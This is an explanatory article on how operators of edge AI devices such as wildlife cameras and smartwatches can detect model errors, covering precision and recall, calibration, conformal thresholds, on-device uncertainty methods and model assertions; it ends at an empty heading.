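# Recognising bad decisions made by edge AI systems and deciding what they should send to the cloud

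## What is edge AI, and why do its mistakes go unseen?

Edge AI means running a machine-learning model on or beside the device that gathers the data, instead of sending the data to a distant server for analysis. Some trail cameras, forest microphones, watches, vehicles and satellites now work this way, as do parts of factories and electricity grids. Computer Weekly describes controllers that check the temperature and vibration of machines for signs of a coming fault, and substations that process their readings on site and send only the relevant part to the cloud. An *edge device* gathers data and runs a model on site, with limited memory, energy and connectivity. Its small model is the *local model*. Many devices can also use a *remote model*, a larger one on a server or in the cloud.

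### From the sensor to the message

An edge system needs a sensor, a chip, a model and usually a radio. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026) reviews 82 studies of such systems in ecology and stresses that a choice about any one part limits the others. A microcontroller draws milliwatts and can run for a year unattended, but it has only kilobytes of working memory, so the model has to be tiny. A single-board computer such as the Raspberry Pi can run a much larger model but drains its battery sooner. Engineers shrink models to fit, most often by quantisation, which means storing each parameter as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. This saves about three quarters of the memory but leaves only 256 possible values per parameter.

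*Real-time alerts from AI-enabled camera traps using the Iridium satellite network* (Whytock, Suijten and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole sequence, from picture to alert, in elephant cameras tested in Gabon. When the camera takes a picture, a small radio board inside it wakes a Raspberry Pi mounted higher up a nearby tree. The Raspberry Pi fetches the picture over a local Wi-Fi network and runs a classifier that labels it as elephant, human or other. A modem then sends the label, time, location and battery status by satellite, but not the picture, and a cloud service turns this information into a WhatsApp message for the rangers. The median delay from picture to alert was 7.35 minutes.

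It stays there partly because the satellite link is slow and expensive. Vuilliomenet and colleagues list Iridium at 2.4 kilobits a second, so a one-megabyte photograph would take most of an hour to send, and Whytock and colleagues put the price of sending even an extremely compressed thumbnail at $2. Energy can be the tighter limit. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Chou and colleagues (2026) ran solar-powered cameras at 18 salmon rivers on the Pacific coast of North America. The camera and edge computer typically drew less than 10 watts, but the satellite terminal drew 66 watts while transmitting and took about three minutes at 50 watts to wake. During the worst overcast weather at one site, the panels produced 21 watt-hours in a day, enough for less than 20 minutes of transmission.

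Local processing also saves time. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* calls for detection within a few seconds when a polar bear is in a town or an elephant is near a railway line. Local processing also keeps sensitive pictures on site. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, notes that camera traps routinely photograph people, and that a stream of time-stamped rhinoceros pictures from identified cameras is effectively a live map of the animals' locations.

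Models small enough to run on a device are usually less accurate than large ones. *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (Moothedath, Champati and Gross, 2023) compares two image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. A half-megabyte model is right 39.5% of the time, while a model of several gigabytes is right 91% of the time. Real devices mostly face easier tasks, so the gap in the field may be much smaller, but the small model will still make mistakes that the large one would not.

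### An example camera

A hypothetical wildlife camera takes 10,000 images a day and labels each one "animal" or "empty". It sends detections as short text messages, and its connection can also carry 200 images a day, 2% of those it takes. All of these figures are invented to show what an operator can and cannot learn from such a device. One day's decisions compare with the *ground truth*, meaning what was really in front of the lens, as follows.

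| | Animal present | No animal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera reports an animal | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Camera calls the image empty | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | 337 | 9,663 | 10,000 |

The 60 reports of animals that were not there are *false alarms*, or false positives. The 97 animals that the camera failed to report are *missed events*, or false negatives. That is 157 errors in 10,000 decisions, so the accuracy is 98.4%, but a camera that had no model and labelled every image empty would still score 96.6%.

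Two other measures are more informative when most images are empty. *Precision* is the share of reports that are right: 240 of 300, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of real events that the device reports: 240 of 337, or 71%. One can rise while the other falls, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the reports are for. Vuilliomenet and colleagues give the example of MegaDetector, a widely used animal detector for camera-trap images. Its fifth version has 121 million parameters, a precision of 96% and a recall of 73%. A compact sixth version has 22 million parameters, a precision of 92% and a recall of 85%, so a larger share of its reports are false alarms, but it misses far fewer animals.

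A model's *confidence* is the score it attaches to its own answer, usually the largest of its output probabilities. The example camera makes 500 low-confidence decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and 9,500 high-confidence decisions, of which 57 are wrong. Low confidence is therefore a useful sign of error, but more than a third of the errors occur with high confidence.

### Why the errors stay out of sight

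The operator of the example camera would not have the table above, only 300 text messages. The operator could check each message against its picture, but the connection has room for only 200 pictures, so some false alarms would go unchecked even if all 200 were used for this. Missed animals are harder to detect because, as Fergus writes, "an animal that is missed raises no alert at all". To the operator, the 97 missed animals look exactly like the 9,603 images that really were empty. Checking the messages can therefore give an estimate of precision but not, on its own, of recall.

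Silence can also mean that the device has stopped working. In the Gabon trial, the cameras took 814 pictures and 226 of the alerts never arrived. Of these, 72 were lost because the computer, two metres above the ground under dense canopy, could not reach the satellite, and 154 because a charging fault emptied a battery after six days. A ranger waiting for messages would have struggled to tell either failure from a quiet week. TechTarget's *6 edge monitoring best practices in the cloud* describes the same problem in ordinary computing, where some edge devices produce no monitoring data and their faults can go unnoticed until a service fails.

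Mistakes are also hard to see without correct labels to check against. Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023), who built a system for monitoring models on phones, note in *Nazar* that operators have no ground truth because users do not label their data. The device has no ground truth either. Moothedath and colleagues point out that if it could look up the right answer, it would not need the model. Whytock and colleagues could report a precision of 82% and a recall of 86% for elephants only because they had the pictures afterwards and one of them validated every label by hand. That is reasonable for the 571 images in their analysis, but not for 10,000 a day.

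Health devices also give no sign when they miss something. Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper September 2025* (2025) describes a watch feature that analyses data from the optical heart sensor in the background over 30-day periods and notifies the wearer if it finds signs of high blood pressure. In a trial that analysed 1,863 people and used home blood-pressure monitors as the reference, the feature's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was 41.2%, according to a summary of the regulatory file on the Innolitics site. The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* quotes an editorial in which public-health experts say that 59% of wearers with undiagnosed hypertension will get no alert, and that some may take this as reassurance. That trial measured the misses, but for irregular heart rhythms, according to *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million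 days of ECG data?*, around half a billion smartwatches carry a suitable sensor and their sensitivity in different populations is unknown.

### Wrong predictions and bad decisions

A prediction is wrong if it disagrees with the ground truth. Whether a decision is bad also depends on the threshold that determines if the model's score produces a report, and on what a person or machine does in response. In the software that Fergus describes, each project sets a minimum confidence for each species it wants reported, with a default of 0.50. At that default, an image that scores 0.45 for elephant goes unreported. The score may be fair for a grey shape behind a bush, but not reporting it may still be the wrong decision if the shape is an elephant heading for a farmer's crops.

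The right threshold depends on the loss from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the animal is there, *M* the loss from a missed event and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The average loss is *pM* from staying silent and (1 − *p*)*F* from reporting, so reporting is better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The threshold is 0.5 if the two losses are equal, and 0.1 if the loss from a miss is nine times as large. This assumes that the model's score matches the real probability, which is often untrue. For the example camera, if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 97 missed events would account for 94% of the day's losses, although they are only 62% of the errors.

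The harm a mistake does also depends on how the system's output is used. At one Kenyan site in Fergus's study, an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared by the local community. A false alarm there opens the valve when no elephant is present, whereas one sent to a ranger's inbox wastes only a moment of the ranger's time.

Moving a threshold does not make a model better at telling one thing from another. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, alleged in a complaint that Evolv's AI weapons scanners missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, one scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

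### Where the errors come from

Many errors come from ordinary inputs that are hard to classify. The best model in Fergus's comparison, tested on African camera-trap pictures, labelled 93 images of impala as common duiker and 90 of spotted hyena as jackal. The model had seen all four animals in training, but the animals in each pair look alike, especially in infrared images taken at night.

A *corrupted input* is a familiar scene or sound degraded by fog, noise, dirt or a failing sensor. The fisheries experts who worked with Fang and colleagues repeatedly saw the system mistake air bubbles, drifting debris, bands of glare and plumes of muddy water for something of interest. An *unfamiliar input* is of a kind that was not in the training data, such as Indian street signs for a driving model from the United States, an example given by Hao and colleagues. An input can also be only partly unfamiliar.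 Fergus ran four models on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from the training data of the regional models. The pictures showed mostly familiar species in new places. Two of the models, which locate and name the animal in a single step, found nothing in about a quarter of the images. Every image contained an animal, so in the field those failures would have gone unreported.

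*Drift* is a change over time, after a model is deployed, in its inputs or in how they relate to the right answer. Fang and colleagues observed that rivers turned turbid, vegetation grew and the light changed with the season at their sites. Drift overlaps with the other causes because it may produce corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. Unlike them, it gradually makes the accuracy measured at launch out of date.

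Some errors have little to do with the model's ability. An early version of Fergus's software opened a picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the fragment and sent no alert. Pairing a model with the wrong list of class names produces labels that are, in his words, "confidently wrong rather than obviously broken". Hao and colleagues warn that quantisation can lower accuracy for particular classes and that the loss is hard to predict. Retraining the model would not fix the half-read picture, so it helps to find the cause of an error before choosing a fix.

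### What sending data is for

Given 200 images a day, which ones should the example camera send? The answer depends on the purpose, and there are at least four.

When an operator wants a better answer immediately, the device can send a doubtful input to the remote model and use the reply, which is known as *offloading*. Moothedath and colleagues weigh the burden of an upload against the harm of a wrong answer. Low-confidence images are the natural candidates because 200 of them would contain about 40 errors for the remote model to correct.

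Those same 200 images would give an error rate of 20%, when the camera's true rate is 1.6%. To measure the true rate, somebody has to check a random sample that includes confident answers and apparently empty images, even though most of the sample will be uninteresting.

Improving the model requires examples it can learn from, such as a new species or a new kind of weather, and another picture of the same wet branch adds little. In Hao and colleagues' system, phones send a short log entry for every decision and, by default, 1% of their inputs, which the system uses to adapt the model.

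People who review decisions need enough evidence to judge them. A still picture may be enough to confirm an elephant sighting, but it cannot show whether a salmon was swimming upstream, so Fang and colleagues send a clip when the task depends on movement. Most of their upload budget goes to clips that score well against the experts' stated interests. Reviewing only those clips would probably miss relevant events with low scores, so they also reserve a small share for "sentinel" clips, which the system picks at random or because its assessment is uncertain. Sentinel clips use the same battery and satellite link as the clips the experts asked for.

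## Can a device tell from its own confidence that it is wrong?

The example camera should send the images it is least confident about only if low confidence usually goes with error. On inputs that resemble the training data, it usually does. In fog, or when something unfamiliar appears, a small model can stay confident while most of its answers are wrong. Researchers have built methods that give better warning of such errors and still fit on a cheap chip, but have tested them mostly on inputs artificially damaged with software.

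### Where confidence comes from

A classifier first computes a score for each class, which can be any number. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities. With three classes and scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, the probability of the first class is

*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)]

Suppose a camera's model scores a picture 2.0 for elephant, 1.0 for buffalo and 0.1 for human. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21. Dividing each by the total gives 66%, 24% and 10%, so the answer is "elephant" with 66% confidence.

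The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1 would also give 66%. It measures how far the winning class is ahead, not how well the picture matches any class. The three probabilities add up to 100% even if the picture shows something outside the three classes, such as a tractor. Doubling the original scores to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2 doubles the differences, which raises the confidence to 86% without changing the answer.

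### Whether 80% means 80%

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration matters whenever an operator sets a threshold by weighing missed events against false alarms. For example, a threshold of 0.10 will produce more false alarms than intended if only 3% of the images that score 0.10 contain an animal.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts labelled decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the decisions:

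ECE = Σ (decisions in bin / all decisions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for the example camera, with invented average confidences and only two bins.

| | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 500 | 400 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 0.100 | 0.00500 |
| High confidence | 9,500 | 9,443 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.00475 |

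The camera makes 57 errors in its 9,500 high-confidence decisions, where an average confidence of 99.9% implies nine or ten, yet its ECE is only 0.00975. It is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other, and ECE counts both gaps in the same way. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) adds that ECE depends on the number of bins and that a few crowded bins near 100% tend to dominate it. The paper puts more weight on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what was really there, and on negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model heavily for giving the right answer a very low probability.

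Good calibration does not make a model useful. If 96.63% of images were empty, a camera that called every image empty with 96.63% confidence would have an ECE of zero.

*Temperature scaling* can improve calibration with little computation. After training, an engineer picks a single number, the temperature, that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples kept out of training when all the scores are divided by it before the softmax step. A temperature of 2 turns the elephant picture's scores into 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05 and lowers the confidence from 66% to 50%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With only two classes, as in the example camera, the order of the images from least to most confident also stays the same. Temperature scaling could therefore correct the camera's percentages, but it would not change which 200 images have the lowest confidence.

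### Accepting some answers and withholding others

Choosing which images to send requires ranking the device's decisions so that wrong ones come near the top. Researchers usually measure the quality of this ranking by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that an error detector scores a random wrong decision as more suspect than a random right one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

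Suppose the example camera recorded only whether its confidence was low or high. Confidence would be low for 64% of wrong decisions (100 of 157) and 4% of right ones (400 of 9,843), which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Although that score is fairly good, four out of five low-confidence decisions (400 of 500) would be right.

A device can also act on its confident answers and withhold the rest, an approach called selective classification. *Coverage* is the share of decisions it accepts, and *risk* is the error rate among those. If the example camera accepts everything, its risk is 1.57%. If it withholds the 500 low-confidence decisions, coverage falls to 95% and risk to 0.6%. A perfect detector would withhold only the 157 errors, reducing the risk to zero. The camera's connection can carry only 200 of the 500 withheld images, so the camera needs a default for the other 300, such as saving them to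 its memory card for later.

Operators often set the threshold by trial and error on labelled data. A *conformal threshold* comes with a statistical guarantee. To set one, an operator might label 99 images from the camera and score each by subtracting the probability the model gave the right label from 1, so a probability of 95% gives a score of 0.05. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. For a new image, the device scores each possible label in the same way and keeps those that score at or below the threshold. If one label remains, the device can accept it. If more than one remains, it should withhold the decision.

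If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right label therefore remains at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is. With *n* labelled examples and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The guarantee requires the old and new images to be *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. If the operator labelled images in the dry season and the new images are foggy, the guarantee no longer holds. It is also an average over all images, so a camera that called everything empty would be right 96.6% of the time and meet a 95% guarantee while missing every animal. A separate threshold for images that contain animals would prevent this, but a random sample of 99 images would include only about three with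 animals. The guarantee also does not cover the accepted answers on their own, which could be right less than 95% of the time.

### What fog does to confidence

Ghanathe and Wilton tested four sizes of ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. They then tested them on copies of the pictures with artificial fog, frost, noise, blur and other damage. The largest network's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, and its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.43. If its confidence was consistently too high, it was about 68% confident on average while getting three in four answers wrong.

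The three smaller networks were also inaccurate, scoring 20% to 27% on the damaged pictures, but their calibration errors were lower, at 0.25 to 0.28. Ghanathe and Wilton conclude that smaller models are less overconfident, which would help small devices. Their figures support this only in part. In fog, average confidence fell by 30% in the smallest network and by only 11% in the largest. But with random noise, it fell by 7% in the smallest and 13% in the largest, and rose slightly in the second smallest. The smallest network also had a higher calibration error than the next two. The study tested only four versions of one network on one dataset, which is limited evidence for a general rule.

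The damage in this comparison was probably severe. Elsewhere in the same paper, a method built on a ResNet of similar size has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.64 on corrupted CIFAR-10, far above the plain network's 27% here. Lighter fog would presumably harm accuracy and calibration less.

Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because an engineer chooses the temperature using clean inputs and the device then applies the same temperature to clear and foggy pictures. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it improved the plain model's negative log-likelihood on clean images from 0.29 to 0.20. However, the score for how well the model's confidence revealed a fall in accuracy on damaged digits dropped from 0.54 to 0.47.

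### Several opinions from one small model

One remedy is to compare several models. In a *deep ensemble*, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points, run each input through all the copies and average their probabilities. Training teaches the copies to agree on inputs like those in the training data, but it doesn't push them towards the same mistake on an unfamiliar input. If three copies put the probability of "elephant" at 95%, 90% and 25%, the average is 70%, lower than two of them would give alone. The main drawback is that five copies need about five times the computing. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* examines how to reduce this by running further copies only when the first ones give an uncertain result, although a device would still have to store them all.

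*Monte Carlo dropout* runs each input through a single network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time. This saves memory but not time or energy.

*Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Qendro, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) takes several answers from a single pass through one network. A neural network processes an input in layers, and an *early exit* is a small classifier attached partway through. Each exit gives its own answer, and the device averages these with the final one. Early layers extract only simple features, so early exits tend to give worse answers. When Ghanathe and Wilton added two basic exits to a CIFAR-10 network, the exits were right 60% and 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the final output. Bigger exits do better, but they added 397,000 parameters to that network, and the device has to hold large intermediate results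 in working memory.

QUTE, Ghanathe and Wilton's own method, uses early exits only during training. It adds one extra output head at the end of the network for each exit. Each exit and its head contain an identical small layer, and before every batch of training examples, the training program copies this layer's weights from the exit to the head. The head therefore processes the network's final features with weights that suit an earlier stage. Because the exits sit at different depths, the heads end up different from one another. After training, the engineer deletes the exits and the original output, which tended to be overconfident, and the device averages the answers of the remaining heads. The heads add only 8,200 parameters to the CIFAR-10 network. When Ghanathe and Wilton left out the copying step, the network became 15% worse on average at detecting falls in accuracy, so copying the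 weights seems to help.

They measured resource use on a microcontroller with 256 KB of flash storage, 64 KB of working memory and a typical power draw of 25 milliwatts. The two tasks were recognising ten spoken keywords and classifying CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Keywords: size | Keywords: time | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 85 KB | 161 ms | 188 KB | 291 ms |
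| QUTE | 93 KB | 173 ms | 201 KB | 298 ms |
| Deep ensemble of two | 111 KB | 321 ms | too large | – |
| Early-exit ensemble | 158 KB | 376 ms | too large | – |

On CIFAR-10, the early-exit ensemble was 270 KB too big for the board, but the deep ensemble was only 1.9 KB too big and might fit if the code were trimmed slightly. The stronger objection to the deep ensemble is its running time, because its two networks take twice as long as one on a chip that cannot run them in parallel. QUTE added less than 8% to the running time in both tasks.

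### How well QUTE works

Ghanathe and Wilton first tested whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on a mixture of clean and damaged inputs. They then tested whether it separates correctly classified inputs from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothes for the digit model, other spoken words for the keyword model and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model. All the figures below are AUROCs.

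| Test | Plain confidence | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble | QUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors: digits | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Errors: keywords | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Errors: CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar: digits | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar: keywords | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Unfamiliar: CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

For keywords, plain confidence is within 0.01 of the best method in both tests and adds no work. For CIFAR-10, QUTE beats plain confidence by 0.02 in one test and 0.03 in the other. An operator with a similar model might reasonably decide that gains this small don't justify the added work.

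The digit model's AUROC of 0.07 is far worse than guessing. In 93% of random pairs, the model was more confident about the piece of clothing than about the digit it had classified correctly. This may be because a picture of a shirt contains many more bright pixels than a thin pen stroke, which could make all the scores larger and so raise the confidence, as doubling the scores did for the elephant. Reversing the ranking would give 0.93, but nobody would know to do so without first seeing the clothes, and it would turn the 0.75 for ordinary errors into 0.25. The best argument for QUTE is its 0.84 on the same test. An operator cannot tell in advance whether a given model will behave like the keyword model or the digit model when it meets something new.

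In another test, Ghanathe and Wilton checked whether confidence can reveal a fall in accuracy over time. They ran each model on clean inputs and calculated the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy across every window of 100 consecutive decisions. They then followed these inputs with an equal number of damaged ones. They counted a fall as real if accuracy over the last 100 decisions was at least three standard deviations below the clean mean. The detector, which had no labels, raised an alarm when average confidence over the same 100 decisions fell below a threshold. They tried a range of thresholds and summarised the results as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

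QUTE scored 0.63 on digits and 0.61 on keywords, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for plain confidence. The early-exit ensemble matched QUTE on digits and scored 0.58 on keywords. On CIFAR-10, QUTE's score rose from 0.30 for the mildest damage to 0.78 for the most severe, so it would often miss mild damage.

Monte Carlo dropout did badly on this test even where it was well calibrated. On clean pictures from a task with 200 classes, its median confidence of 0.345 nearly matched its accuracy of 34%. On damaged pictures its confidence fell only to 0.27, too small a drop to detect reliably. QUTE was overconfident on the clean pictures, but its median confidence fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on the damaged ones, which was easier to detect.

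The rule also works less well where events are rare. The example camera is 98.4% accurate, so if its errors are independent, the standard deviation over 100 decisions is about 1.2 percentage points, and an alarm would be correct only when at least six of the last 100 decisions were wrong. If the camera stopped recognising animals and called everything empty, it would make three or four errors per 100, which would usually not count as a fall in accuracy. In such cases, an operator would do better to define a fall by recall, and to compare longer periods or groups of devices.

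### Looking inside the network, or back in time

In August 2025, a team at Mohammed First University in Morocco posted two more methods for microcontrollers. In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) check the network's middle layers for signs of a problem instead of its final scores. They argue that a damaged input makes the step from one layer to the next look unusual before it lowers the network's confidence.

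SNAP-UQ attaches a small predictor at two points in the network. Each predictor takes a compressed version of one layer's output and predicts the next layer's output, channel by channel, along with how much each channel normally varies. The device then compares the prediction with the actual output. For each channel it calculates

[(actual − predicted) / normal variation]²

and averages the results into a single surprise score. A channel with a predicted value of 2.0, a normal variation of 0.5 and an actual value of 3.5 contributes 9, where about 1 would be typical. A final formula can combine the surprise score with ordinary confidence to estimate the chance of an error.

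SNAP-UQ separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.90 on digits, 0.94 on keywords and 0.87 on CIFAR-10, slightly above QUTE's. For unfamiliar inputs, its AUROCs were 0.86, 0.92 and 0.94. It also detected falls in accuracy sooner than plain confidence did, with a median delay of 24 inputs instead of 42 on digits, and 41 instead of 67 on keywords.

The small differences need careful interpretation. The engineer fits SNAP-UQ's final formula to labelled examples that already include damaged or unfamiliar inputs, whereas QUTE needs only the ordinary training data. On the small board, SNAP-UQ's keyword program took 118 KB and 113 milliseconds, compared with 140 KB and 170 milliseconds for the plain model. Adding a monitor cannot by itself make a model smaller and faster, so some of this saving must come from differences in how Lamaakal and colleagues built the two programs.

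*TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) uses recent inputs instead. The device keeps a history of 16 inputs for images or 20 for sound and compares the current input with those one, two and four steps earlier. It checks how much the class probabilities and the network's final features have changed, and whether the answer is still the same. A formula combines these three signals with the current confidence. On the same tests, TCUQ's AUROCs were between 0.84 and 0.93, equal to QUTE's or up to 0.02 higher. At detecting falls in accuracy, it scored 0.66 on digits and 0.63 on keywords.

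Comparing neighbouring inputs makes more sense for video, where an answer that flickers between "elephant" and "buffalo" is suspect, than for a camera that takes one picture at noon and the next at dusk. The test streams draw on datasets of separate pictures and one-second recordings, so neighbouring inputs have little connection with each other, and it is hard to say what the comparison measured. Slow change is also a problem. If fog thickens over an hour, each picture looks much like the one before it, and a steady wrong answer is taken as a sign that the model is working well.

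TCUQ also has what Lamaakal and colleagues call a streaming conformal layer. It sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the device's own recent suspicion scores, the 90th by default, and limits the long-run share of answers the device may withhold, to 15% by default. The layer uses no labels, so it controls how many answers the device withholds, not how many of the accepted ones are wrong, and the guarantee of an ordinary conformal threshold does not carry over. If every picture became foggy, all the scores would rise, the threshold would rise with them and the device would go back to accepting most of its answers.

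*A cascade framework for on-device uncertainty-aware event detection on microcontrollers* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outputs two amounts of evidence for each kind of event, α for the event and β against it. The probability of the event is α / (α + β) and the uncertainty is 2 / (α + β). If α is 9 and β is 1, the probability is 90% and the uncertainty is 0.2. If α is 90 and β is 10, the probability is still 90% but the uncertainty is only 0.02, a difference that softmax cannot show. The network has exits at three depths, and the device stops at the first one where uncertainty is low enough, which saves energy on easy inputs.

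They tested this on in-ear audio, spoken keywords, heartbeats and wrist movements. Their method ran up to 8.6 times faster than ensembles and used 55% less memory, with competitive accuracy. They also stripped unused code from the machine-learning library, cutting its flash use from 122 KB to 32 KB in one case. A similar saving would far exceed the 1.9 KB by which the deep ensemble was too big for Ghanathe and Wilton's board.

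It is less clear how far to trust the uncertainty figure. The main training formula depends only on the ratio of α to β, so doubling both would leave it unchanged, and it does not directly train the network to produce little evidence for a strange input. Jia and colleagues found that storing the model's parameters as 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by at most 1%, but they left its effect on calibration for later work. Their heartbeat test had 500 examples, with only one from the rarest class.

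### From test sets to the field

Ghanathe and Wilton published QUTE at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and Lamaakal and colleagues published SNAP-UQ at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Both papers were peer reviewed, but reviewers do not normally rerun experiments. All 42 AUROCs in the SNAP-UQ paper for the seven rival methods, including the odd 0.07, match those in the QUTE paper to two decimal places. This would be a remarkable coincidence if Lamaakal and colleagues had run the methods themselves, because their digit model is 99% accurate and the one in the QUTE paper is about 91% accurate. They may have taken the figures from the earlier paper, in which case their comparisons are not an outside check on QUTE, and a lead of 0.01 or 0.03 over QUTE could simply reflect a different underlying model. They have released SNAP-UQ's code,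 which should make it easier for others to check.

The artificial damage resembles field conditions only in part. Fog, frost, motion blur and sensor noise all affect real cameras, and the test sets cover each at several strengths. But software adds one kind of damage at a time to a clear picture. A real camera may have to work in fog and darkness with a dirty lens, after an elephant has knocked it out of position. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) lists sensor noise, environmental drift, and changes in how a device is mounted and how people use it as conditions that embedded systems often meet. Air bubbles and muddy water caused problems for Fang and colleagues' salmon cameras, and neither is among CIFAR-10's 19 standard kinds of damage.

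A method's success at detecting one kind of problem is also weak evidence that it will detect another. Ghanathe and Wilton tested G-ODIN, a method designed to spot unfamiliar inputs. It was the best of their methods at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.95, but worse than plain confidence at detecting falls in accuracy on damaged digits and keywords. A method that works in artificial fog could likewise fail in real fog. Lamaakal and colleagues list long field studies of TCUQ as future work. Until such studies are done, an operator who relies on confidence should collect some bad-weather pictures from the camera's memory card, label them and check whether confidence falls when the answers are wrong.

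## How can mistakes made with high confidence be caught?

Of the example camera's 9,500 high-confidence answers each day, 57 are wrong. Suppose one of them is a leopard in deep shade that the model labels "empty" with 99.9% confidence. A threshold high enough to flag that picture would also flag every correct answer with a lower score, possibly thousands a day. Checking 200 high-confidence pictures at random would find about one error. To find more, an operator needs evidence beyond the model's score, such as the pictures taken just before and after, a second sensor, a different model's answer, known facts about the subject being monitored (hearts or traffic, for example), or a later record of what happened.

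### Checks that fit in a short program

A *model assertion* is a short program that checks a model's outputs for something that should not happen. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach, adapting it from the checks that programmers write into ordinary software. An assertion takes recent inputs and outputs from one or more models and returns a severity score, where 0 means that it found nothing wrong. It needs no labels or access to the model's internals, but the mistake must keep recurring in a recognisable form. Kang and colleagues collected several such mistakes from people who worked with ML models.

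Their flicker check came from traffic video. An object detector trained on still photographs processes each frame separately and draws a box around each vehicle. In one example it found a car, missed it in the next frame and found it again in the one after, although a real car cannot vanish for a fraction of a second. The program gives each new box a number, which it keeps from frame to frame while the box persists. The developer sets a minimum time, and the program allows each numbered object to appear or disappear only once within any period of that length. A car that drives into view passes the check, but one that appears, disappears and reappears within that period is flagged.

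Another check applies to driving systems, which may run one model on camera images and another on point clouds from LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The program projects each three-dimensional box from the LIDAR model onto the camera image and looks for an overlapping box from the camera model. The severity score is the number of LIDAR boxes without a match. Kang and colleagues' example would miss a car that only the camera model found, so a developer would have to add the reverse comparison.

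The heart-rhythm check is based on European cardiology guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. It flags a model's answers if they change from normal to atrial fibrillation and back within 30 seconds. The 30-second minimum is a diagnostic convention, so a ten-second burst of irregular rhythm may be real but too short to count.

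### What the checks found

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions. For each one, they picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model had made a mistake. The line counts below include shared helper functions, such as the one that calculates how much two boxes overlap.

| Check | What sets it off | Lines of code | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes and comes back | 60 | 96% |
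| Appear | A vehicle shows up only briefly | 35 | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| Sensor agreement | Camera and LIDAR boxes do not match | 28 | 98% |
| Heart rhythm | The answer changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| TV news | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 39 | 100% |

Together, the flicker and appear checks flagged eight cases where the detector was right, because the program had linked the boxes incorrectly between frames. Each check was scored on only 50 cases, so even one with a perfect score could have a true precision of about 94%. The television footage also came from 50 hours that the research lab supplying it already knew to be problematic, which would make it easier to score well.

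Kang and colleagues also looked at the ten most confident errors found by each of the three video checks. Some had higher confidence than 94% of all the boxes in the video, so a reviewer who started with the least confident box would have had to look through 94% of the boxes before reaching them. In the flicker cases, the missing car had no box and therefore no confidence score, so they used the average confidence of the boxes around it. A threshold applied only to the boxes a detector reports could not have flagged the missing car.

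### Newer rules

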